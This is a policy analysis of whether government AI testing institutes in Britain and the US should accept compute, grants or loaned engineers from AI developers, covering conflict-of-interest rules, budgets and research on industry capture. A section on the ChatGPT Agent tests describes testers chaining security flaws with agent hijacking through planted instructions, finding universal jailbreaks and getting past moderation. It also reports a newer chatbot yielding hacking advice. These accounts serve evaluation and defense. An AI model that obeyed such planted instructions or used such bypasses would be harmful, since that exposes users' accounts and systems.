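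A loan from a developer to CAISSI would fit these assumptions badly. The lawyers also look at whether the agency and the company have substantial dealings, and CAISSI is a tiny body that works mainly with a handful of developers. The Office of Legal Counsel suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship with an agency might choose not to let its employee work there as a precaution, though it did not think the law required this.

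Some ethics lawyers object to the program even for ordinary technology work. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been out of the question then. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing technologists it had pushed out with people who might still be beholden to a company. Kupor has promised guardrails against conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2026).

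So far the program has borrowed few managers. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) reported in May that about 15 managers were waiting for placements and that the first would work at OPM. The director, Kevin Hennecken, could not say which company that manager came from. FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* confirmed in June that the manager had started. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the program's published project types do not include AI evaluation, although it thinks such work would fit.

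### Engineers who stay with the company

Engineers who help a tester as part of their ordinary jobs are doing their employer's work. The employer pays them and decides how much time they can spend helping. The American limits on volunteers and outside pay probably do not affect them.

It is unclear how much of this help the developers have promised. CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI are based on memorandums of understanding, which the parties have renegotiated since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

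The testers know whom the engineer works for, so they can at least allow for the conflict of interest, but they may still have to rely on explanations they cannot check. If a model does something alarming and the developer's engineer blames a faulty setup, AISI may need that engineer's help to find out whether this is true.

### Permanent hires and officials who leave

Someone who leaves a developer for good to join a tester has no manager at the company and no job waiting there. Technology workers typically forfeit their unvested stock when they resign. They may still have friends at the company, vested shares, or hopes of going back. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, removed one such tie by selling his Anthropic shares.

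Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, reportedly surrendered Anthropic equity to lead CAISSI in April 2026, giving up more than a loaned engineer would have to. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post account, based on anonymous sources, that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced Burns out that Thursday because of the connection to Anthropic.

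The Commerce Department described the episode more gently. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In this version, the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still onboarding. Both accounts could be true, since a new director might well spend the first four days that way. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026).

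Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a supply-chain risk. Meanwhile, OPM was recruiting managers who would remain employees of companies such as OpenAI and xAI. The objection to Burns therefore seems to have been about Anthropic rather than developers' staff in general. Giving up equity removed a financial interest, but it did not protect Burns from the administration's dispute with a former employer.

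Elizabeth Kelly moved in the opposite direction, from government to industry. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. No company had lent her to the government, so the concern is instead that an official might go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Her move alone does not show that this happened. Section 208 requires officials to stay out of matters affecting a company once they start negotiating for a job there, but it does not cover hopes they keep to themselves.

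British departments can attach conditions when officials leave for outside jobs. DSIT (2026) published the case of its head of AI incubation, who left on March 31, 2026 and started at the Tony Blair Institute 13 days later. The department told the official to avoid, for the rest of their time in government, commercial discussions that might involve the institute.

### Confirmed loans from developers

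None of these cases is a confirmed loan from a developer to a government tester. The first Tech Force manager went to OPM, and Burns had already left Anthropic. DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* describes a $1 million grant from Meta, made through the Alan Turing Institute, that paid for AI specialists to work in the British government for a year. These fellows were not on loan from Meta, and the grant was for tools to improve public services, not for testing models.

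It is unclear whether developers also lend engineers to Japan's AI Safety Institute, or who would pay them. The institute opened in 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan.

The absence of confirmed loans is weak evidence that none have taken place, because secondments can be hard to see from outside. For example, the Faculty placement is unexplained, and the company behind the first Tech Force manager is unnamed. A developer's engineer could also have joined CAISI as a guest researcher or worked on a joint project without any public announcement.

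## The case for accepting company help

Supporters of company help argue that government testers have little money, that new models arrive faster than budgets grow, and that many of the people who understand those models work for the developers. A tester that turns down help may therefore miss dangers it could have found.

### Pay, speed and expertise

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, according to The New York Times. Many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. A $4 million package spread over four years would be worth $1 million a year, about five times that maximum. Ten engineers at that rate would use up CAISI's annual appropriation, or about an eighth of AISI's £60 million. When a company lends an engineer, or just sends one to a meeting, the government tester gets expertise it probably couldn't afford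 at market rates.

Companies can also provide help faster than governments can. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that she loses sleep over "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments". Congress sets CAISI's budget once a year, while OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 the following month. If a tester finds something worrying and has to request more money for computing, the developer may have replaced the model before the money arrives, whereas a company could add computing credits within days.

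Testing also takes more work than it used to. Many models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of an agent booking a flight. Older tests checked only whether it had booked the right one. An agent could do that and still make a huge mistake along the way, which testers will see only if they look at every step.

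*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Moritz von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, argues that the expertise needed to govern advanced AI sits almost entirely inside the companies. But Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the expertise needed to test for national security risks as "uniquely held" by the two government testers and the agencies they work with. Both could be right about different kinds of knowledge. A Microsoft engineer knows how the company's filters work, while a government biologist with a security clearance may know which answers would help someone build a weapon. If so, developers need the testers too, which gives the testers some bargaining power.

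Supporters can also argue that a strong test with company help protects the public better than a weak independent one. Suppose a model has ten serious flaws. A tester working alone finds three and reports them all. With company help, it finds eight but leaves two out of its report to spare the company. The public still learns of six flaws instead of three. In this invented example, refusing help would be better only if the tester hid more than five of the eight.

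But this treats all flaws alike, and the worst flaw is the one a company has the most reason to want kept quiet. Officials can also allow for a test they know was limited, but not for an omission they don't know about.

### What the supporters endorse

Chris Fall, CAISI's director when it signed agreements with three developers in May 2026, said in NIST's announcement, "These expanded industry collaborations help us scale our work in the public interest." The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and information sharing. The announcement mentions no donated compute or loaned engineers, so Fall's remark is weak evidence of support for either.

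British ministers have come closer to endorsing company gifts. After OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quoted David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, calling their support "invaluable". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said, "We can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it." Both were talking about grants to outside researchers, and neither said that a company should help pay for tests of its own models.

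Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said on the same occasion that the hardest problems "won't be solved by any one organisation working in isolation". Glaese wanted independent teams to try different approaches. That is a good reason to fund a university group, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should give compute to the body that tests its models.

Microsoft says that testing for national security and large-scale public safety risks has to be done with governments. Under its American agreement, Microsoft and NIST will develop shared datasets, frameworks and workflows for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. In Britain, Microsoft and AISI will study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's staff will help develop the testing methods, which goes further than providing access to models. Microsoft does not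 mention lending staff to either institute.

OpenAI has also asked for more public money for CAISSI. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, calls on policymakers to make the center permanent, fund it properly and let it offer competitive pay. It also proposes "temporary tours of duty" in government for experienced AI researchers and engineers, but does not specify whether their companies would keep paying them. Under the proposal, CAISSI would get secure computing for classified tests, either from the government or through a formal agreement with a commercial provider.

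Once CAISSI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before release. It could recommend changes but could not block a model. If CAISSI missed its deadline for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, and the public would go without a completed test.

OpenAI has an interest in this arrangement because a well-funded tester that cannot block releases would suit the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spent a week that month urging Congress to fund testing and to reject any requirement for government approval before release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. But the shortage is real, and OpenAI mainly proposes to address it with public money rather than donations.

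### The ChatGPT Agent tests

The most detailed public example of what collaboration can produce is the testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an American effort on the product's security and a separate British one on its safeguards against biological misuse.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to the agent, which helped the team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

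CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because OpenAI's other protections would stop them. The team then found it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. The agency reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

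If CAISI's team had stopped earlier, it might have told OpenAI that both flaws were harmless. This supports the claim that a tester with more time and skill finds more. But the skill came from CAISI, whose team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents. OpenAI mainly contributed early access and a quick repair.

AISI relied more heavily on the company. From May 2025 it tested the biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI supplied:

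- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- helpful-only versions of the models
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for dangerous requests
- special configurations for testing, with some protections and account bans switched off

The two teams also met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again.

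AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many dangerous requests, and configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. In response, OpenAI changed the product, fixed its policy enforcement, and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous content. OpenAI does not claim to have fixed every problem in the reports.

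By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal attacks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account.

The detailed account comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to present the work well. Both governments confirmed the outline. AISI acknowledged the special access, and NIST said the work had led to concrete security improvements. Both referred readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI notes that some of the failures AISI found through its special access would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to reach, so the number of reports overstates the danger to the public.

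The repairs also did not rule out problems in later models. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that AISI's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. This shows why testers need to return for each new model, although it does not show that the biological safeguards had weakened, since hacking is a different kind of misuse.

### Access, compute and loaned staff

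The ChatGPT Agent tests are good evidence that model access and technical answers from a company help government testers. AISI could not have examined an unreleased safeguard or read a monitor's reasoning without OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI's engineers helped as its own employees. In its account of the tests, OpenAI does not mention donated compute credits or an engineer on loan, and it does not say who paid for the model use.

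The argument for donated compute is weaker, because a tester with enough public money could rent the same machines. It depends on public money not coming, or coming too late, which fairly describes the position of CAISSI, whose appropriation has stayed flat while its work has grown. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says that American government bodies, including CAISSI, lack the resources to evaluate the most advanced AI threats independently. If CAISSI finds something alarming after it has spent its computing budget, it might need free credits to investigate. AISI has much more money, so it has less reason to accept them.

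Loaned engineers are harder to replace with money, because some of what they know can't be bought. But an engineer from Google knows most about Google's models, which American recusal rules would probably bar that engineer from working on. A weekly meeting with the company could provide much of the same knowledge without a loan. A loan makes more sense for building general testing tools, especially if the engineer trains the tester's permanent staff.

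Training matters because borrowed staff take their expertise with them when they leave. Von Knebel warns that outside help can increase dependence if a public body doesn't build its own skills, and that understaffed bodies become dependent most easily. If AISI needed a developer's engineer to run its cyber tests this year and nobody else learned how, it would need another engineer next year. Von Knebel wants governments to use outside expertise under safeguards while building their own, and to pay enough to stay independent. This argument supports limited help to a tester that is growing, but gives little support to donations that let a government put off hiring.

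AISI has hired people from OpenAI and Google despite the pay gap, which also weakens the claim that testers must borrow staff. Some people will take a large pay cut for public service, at least for a few years, though there may not be enough of them to staff every tester.

### Testers without regulatory power

Another reply to worries about capture is that AISI and CAISI have little power worth capturing, since they can't make rules or block a release. Araujo and colleagues argued in 2024 that leaving regulation to other agencies makes it easier for these institutes to work with industry. Developers may also speak more openly to a tester that can't punish them for what they reveal.

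This reasoning is weaker because other people act on the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Transformer reported that CAISI is also likely to have a large part in the White House's voluntary standards for models.

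Under OpenAI's proposals, federal agencies could use an advanced AI system only if it had been through a recognized safety evaluation, and CAISSI would certify the private firms that assess developers. Companies would then have even more to gain from CAISSI treating them favorably.

Findings also affect what the public believes. AISI published its results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so few outsiders could check the results. In June, Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its evaluations again. Rishi Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". If people suspect that a developer helped with the evaluation, a favorable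 report will reassure them less, even if it is accurate.

Araujo and colleagues also describe a worry that voluntary cooperation could reduce support for effective regulation. Ministers might point to AISI's tests as a reason not to pass a law. Developers would benefit from that even if they had never influenced a test result.

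## The case that help shapes the testing agenda

Company help could change what a government tester looks for even if nobody interferes with the results. AISI can't test every model for every risk, so it has to choose what to test. Critics worry that gifts and loaned staff would push those choices towards whatever suits the donor, perhaps without the donor asking for anything or the tester noticing.

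### Credits make some tests cheaper

Suppose a tester has $1 million a year for two kinds of test. Automated tests run a model through thousands of hacking tasks, and most of their cost is computing. Volunteer studies measure whether a chatbot helps untrained people do something dangerous, and most of their cost is laboratory space, supervision and payments to volunteers. Each test or study costs $100,000, and the tester splits its money equally, so it runs five of each a year.

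A cloud company then donates $2 million in credits, which cover 80% of the cost of an automated test and none of the cost of a volunteer study. An automated test now costs the tester only $20,000 in cash. If the tester splits its cash as before, it can run 25 automated tests with $500,000 and all of the credits, and still run five volunteer studies with the other $500,000. Volunteer studies fall from 50% of all tests to 17% without any instruction from the donor.

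| | Automated tests | Volunteer studies | Volunteer studies as a share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| $2 million in credits, cash split equally | 25 | 5 | 17% |
| $2 million in credits, equal numbers of tests | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| $2 million in cash, split equally | 15 | 15 | 50% |

With an equal split, the gift brings the total to 30 tests whether it comes as cash or credits, so the restriction on the credits changes only the mix. The tester could restore the balance by moving cash into volunteer studies, but it would run eight tests of each kind and leave $1.36 million in credits unspent. Leaving that much unused would be hard to explain to a minister, especially if the credits were about to expire.

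Real budgets are messier, but there is still a difference in cost. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) urges funders to allow for the higher cost of research with human participants. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that researchers already know more about risks that are easy to measure. For example, researchers can easily spot a model making openly hostile statements about a group of people, but may miss subtler prejudice in the words it associates with them. Credits could widen this gap because they would most benefit the tests that are easiest to automate.

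The tilt could also grow over time. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views already suit it, without interfering in their work. The researchers do honest work, but the funding helps them publish more and win promotion, so their views become more prominent. Something similar could happen inside AISI if a company gave credits to the team that studies hacking and none to the team that studies manipulation. The hacking team would produce more results and have a stronger claim on next year's budget.

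The closest evidence on credits comes from scientific research. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, analyzed 104,226 papers that cited AI models and used the acknowledgments to identify each paper's funders. Papers that acknowledged cloud or model credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar papers to favor an open-weight model. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to favor one. This may be because a donated processor can run any model the researcher chooses, while credits work only on one company's platform.

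This evidence is suggestive but fragile. The gap for credits halves when the analysis adjusts for model size. Among the 61,689 papers with complete information on the authors' countries, it shrinks to 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence is also partly circular, because researchers who apply for OpenAI credits presumably already want to use OpenAI's models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan, who disclose funding from Microsoft and credits from OpenAI, don't claim that credits caused anyone's choice of model. Still, a tester with OpenAI credits would also find OpenAI's models cheaper to test than other companies' models.

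### Findings that might end the help

A tester that relies on a gift has a reason not to upset the donor, and it could avoid doing so without hiding a result. AISI might test a rival's model before the donor's, stop after the quick automated tests, or study a risk that doesn't embarrass any particular company. Staff shortages could also explain any of these decisions, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether AISI was trying not to upset the donor.

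Being able to withhold their next model gives developers more leverage over testers than any gift would, but withdrawing access would be conspicuous. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that all five major American developers had testing agreements with the government, so people would ask why one had left. A company that declined to renew the credits it gives testers would attract much less attention.

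Wei and colleagues list private threats among the ways companies can influence policy, but consider them less relevant in the United States. A tester might hold back even without being threatened if its staff could guess what would annoy the donor.

There seems to be no public evidence that AISI or CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026) has done this. AISI published a critical report on GPT-6 Astra seven months after OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, which suggests the opposite. But this is only one report, and the money was for outside research rather than AISI's tests.

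Private evaluators are probably more exposed to this pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by outside firms they select. This leaves out AISI and CAISSI, but the worry about private firms is reasonable. A firm that publishes a harsh report may lose its next contract, whereas AISI's core budget comes from the government whatever it finds.

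### Loaned staff and the risks they know

An engineer on loan from a developer would arrive with opinions about which dangers matter. Suppose AISI has to choose between more hacking tests and a year-long study of people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. An engineer who has spent three years at Anthropic working on defenses against hackers would probably argue for the hacking tests. The engineer might be sincere and might have better examples than anyone else in the discussion.

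Companies' published research gives some idea of what their staff know best. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias. Only 4% of their papers addressed a group of high-stakes problems that includes persuasion, misinformation and the use of AI in medicine and finance. But the figure for universities was only 6%, so borrowing academics instead of company staff might not help much. The study also counts only published work, and companies may study these problems privately.

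Officials may give a loaned engineer's opinion extra weight. Wei and colleagues use "cultural capture" to mean influence through social ties, such as when officials adopt the views of people they know or look up to. A former congressional staffer told them that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. The staffer also said that having more technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. The experts may have shared the industry's outlook, or they may have recognized unworkable ideas.

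Loaned staff could also affect how testers measure a risk. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, whose researchers used a lenient standard of proof in a study of its products' benefits for well-being. Meta also collaborated on research into the 2020 US election, where the standard for possible harms was stricter. The researchers found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, but treated the result as statistically insignificant. The same result would have counted as an effect under the standard Meta had used for benefits.

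There may be an innocent explanation, since researchers who examine many outcomes at once should require stronger evidence for each. But the example shows how much can depend on a technical choice that few outsiders would notice. An engineer on loan to AISI could face a similar choice when helping to set the score at which a model counts as dangerous.

### What the donor learns

A developer that can read AISI's questions during a test could fix the problems it knows AISI will look for and leave others unfixed, which would improve the model's test results more than its safety.

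AISI might respond by running only older tests on the donated service, so that the developer doesn't see its newest attacks. The free computing would then go to tests the developer already knew about. AISI would have to pay to run the more revealing ones, and might run fewer of them.

Some testing arrangements can limit what developers see. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. The center has also been working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. No public case shows a donor using what it learned from a gift to prepare for a government test.

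### Tools and skills tied to one supplier

The difficulty of switching cloud providers could also shape the testing agenda after a gift has ended. If AISI had built its testing software around Amazon's cloud, a test that needed a different system might take months longer to set up. AISI would then have a reason to favor tests that suited its existing tools.

University research shows how researchers adapt to the resources they can get. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic laboratories produced about 65% of large-scale AI models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2024, companies accounted for 90% of notable models of all sizes, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As computing became more expensive, academics turned to topics that needed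 less of it or studied models that companies had released.

One of those models was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The number of papers about BERT and its close relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when they made up about 3% of the conference's papers. BERT was free and worked well, so researchers may have chosen it without any pressure from Google. But Besiroglu and colleagues argue that companies can encourage research on topics that interest them by choosing which models to release. They also expect academics to scrutinize the largest models less as the gap in computing power grows.

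*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined this reliance in a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a major conference on language processing. Of these, 87 used a model somebody had already trained, and companies make nearly all such models. Industry produced 13.3% of the papers in the field's main archive that year, but more than three times that share of the recent models, datasets and benchmark results the sampled papers relied on.

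The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because 44 of the 100 sampled papers had a company author. Aitken and colleagues say their findings don't prove capture. They also cite earlier research in which academics with industry funding published more and could study more novel topics.

Direct funding from companies is less common than reliance on their models. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These papers received unusually many citations and tended to cite other industry-funded work. Companies may therefore influence what AI researchers discuss even though they fund only a minority of the papers.

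### Interviews and news reports

In their 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, Wei and colleagues also asked how AI companies influence American policy. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that builds general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently and rarely disagreed.

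| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Deference to people with high status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting came first by a small margin. Interviewees described companies running workshops for officials on which AI harms matter and promoting their own voluntary safety policies as a model for regulation. They also said companies influence which measures people use to judge whether a system is safe. A government tester makes similar choices about risks and methods, so these answers are relevant to AISI and CAISI.

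But companies mostly did these things by persuading people, not by giving them anything. Only four interviewees said donations and gifts were an important channel, and the study's examples are political donations and opportunities such as speaking engagements. The closest parallel to donated compute came from a think tank leader, who said academics' dependence on companies' computers can lead to research that is useful to the companies.

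The ranking shows how many experts raised each channel, not how much difference the channel made. Some experts may have been prompted by seeing a list. The researchers found interviewees partly through people they knew, and left out company employees, who might have defended their employers.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues used news reports instead. They identified 27 ways in which companies or sympathetic governments can weaken regulation, including lobbying, sponsoring research and hiring former officials. They looked for these in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits. The other 25 came from a collection researchers had shared on a private forum.

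The choice of articles made a large difference, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Labeling the articles also took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 and had no label in common for 35. They settled their differences through discussion, which probably removed simple mistakes, but another team might still have counted differently.

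Birhane and colleagues consider industry influence over AI regulation an emergency, but they say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or show that any method changed a regulation. An article could count as evidence of a "capture mechanism" even if the company failed to get what it wanted, a much looser standard than the definition Wei and colleagues use. Their list of 27 methods has no separate entry for giving compute or engineers to a government tester.

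### Replies to the argument

Supporters of company help can point out that the tester in the budget example still runs its five volunteer studies and has gained 20 automated tests. If one of those tests reveals a dangerous hacking ability, the public is better off, even though volunteer studies now make up a smaller share of the testing.

This reply is especially strong for CAISI because it has so little money. FedScoop reported in July 2026 that Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would give the center $20 million a year, twice its current appropriation. Obernolte thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million. It would be odd for the center to refuse free tests just to keep its program balanced.

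But the reply depends on volunteer studies keeping their money and staff. Staff have to check and write up 25 sets of automated results, and if they are taken from the volunteer studies, the tester may complete fewer than five of those studies. It could also complete fewer if Congress treated the gift as a reason to cut the tester's funding. If its cash fell from $1 million to $800,000 and was still split equally, the tester could run 20 automated tests but only four volunteer studies.

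Companies and the public also often want the same thing. OpenAI doesn't want its models to help terrorists any more than AISI does. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought some companies could sincerely support prioritizing public health and safety. Company influence on the testing agenda is capture only if it harms the public. If hacking is the most urgent danger, credits that lead to more hacking tests might improve that agenda.

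Company and government interests are less likely to match on risks that come from a product's commercial success. A company that earns more when people spend hours talking to its chatbot has little reason to fund a study of emotional dependence. Even if it didn't oppose the study, giving credits only for other tests would make those tests cheaper by comparison.

The most serious weakness in the case is that none of these studies observed a government tester changing its agenda because of a gift. Most of them count academic papers, and findings about academics apply only partly to AISI. A university researcher can usually change subject when free computing becomes available. AISI has a public budget and a mission set by ministers, who would presumably object if it stopped studying biological weapons because a company had offered computing credits for other work.

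Such a change would also be hard to detect. An outsider would need to know which tests AISI or CAISSI had planned before the gift and which it ran afterwards, but neither publishes a full list, and CAISSI no longer publishes even its assessments. CAISSI's staff also report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the center dropped a line of testing after accepting a gift, the cause could be the White House rather than the donor.

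## The case for paying with public money only

Under the strict version of this position, a government tester would take nothing from developers except model access and answers to technical questions. It would pay for its own compute and employ all its own staff.

A ban on gifts is easy to check, because an outsider would only need to know whether a company had given AISI anything. Judging whether a gift changed AISI's choice of tests is much harder. Paying can also get a tester better terms. A customer can insist on the right to publish, can move to another cloud company if the first refuses, and doesn't lose its computing power because a donor has lost interest.

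Wanting a larger public budget is a more modest position than wanting public money only, and none of the following four proposals would make CAISSI refuse gifts. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) asked Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent, with adequate funding and well-paid, nonpartisan experts, and did not object to company help. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISSI's. The Federation of American Scientists would let partnerships with technology companies cover some of the cost of a bigger center. OpenAI's June 2026 proposals combine more public money with tours of duty for industry engineers.

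### Two plans for a larger CAISSI

The Institute for Progress worked out how much money CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in President Trump's AI Action Plan. A "limited" center, able to run basic tests and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" center, able to do everything in the plan, would cost $84 million. The institute also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

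Most of the $84 million is for staff. The institute assumes that each post costs about $350,000 a year, covering a $195,200 salary, benefits and other costs. It adds 10% for overheads, then adds 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. On these assumptions, $84 million would give the equipped center roughly 180 staff and a little under $6 million a year for compute.

That is not much compute for a center of this size. The earlier example, a test with 2,000 attempts at long tasks, cost $2 million at a mid-range token price. The equipped center could pay for fewer than three such tests a year, and the limited center couldn't pay for one. Both would probably still rely on developers to waive their charges, so the plan does much more to make the centers independent in staff than in compute.

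The Federation of American Scientists has a more expensive plan. The center would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have 80–150 technical staff and its own highly secure computing facility.

### Bills and budgets in Congress

The administration has asked for some of this money. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $27 million for CAISSI, according to the Institute for Progress, which notes that officials prepared the figure before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. NIST's budget slides show an extra $17 million for AI, partly to expand CAISSI, but a cut to NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Congress had not decided on the request by November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft.

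A separate bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give the center a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June, and its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure, according to Roll Call (2026).

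Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising the amount to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. He explained that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need, FedScoop reported. Transformer attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The $100 million figure came from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would also have had the center certify the private auditors of AI companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some of the extra money would therefore have paid for that additional work.

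The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte thought the House could vote on a combined package in December, as reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The science committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, has said she would have backed the $100 million amendment, so the larger sum may have a better chance next year.

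The bill would not limit CAISSI to public money. Its June text doesn't mention gifts, and it would have the Commerce Secretary advise Congress each year on how to fill staff gaps, including through temporary assignments from outside government. The bill would make permanent hiring somewhat easier by letting the center pay up to 15 technical experts salaries as high as the vice president's.

### What full independence would cost

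The rough estimate below is for a center about the size of AISI. The middle case assumes 100 technical and 15 support staff at $350,000 each. The center tests 12 models a year and runs two large tests on each, at $2 million a test. It also rents 512 processors all year, at $4 an hour each, to run open-weight models and develop its methods. The Federation of American Scientists cites 128 to 512 processors as enough for a testing cluster.

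The low case uses the lowest token price from the earlier example and 128 processors. The high case uses the highest token price and assumes spending of $1 million a year on each technical employee, which is closer to what developers pay.

| Annual cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $40 million | $40 million | $105 million |
| Use of developers' models | $10 million | $48 million | $240 million |
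| Rented processors | $4 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Total | $54 million | $106 million | $363 million |

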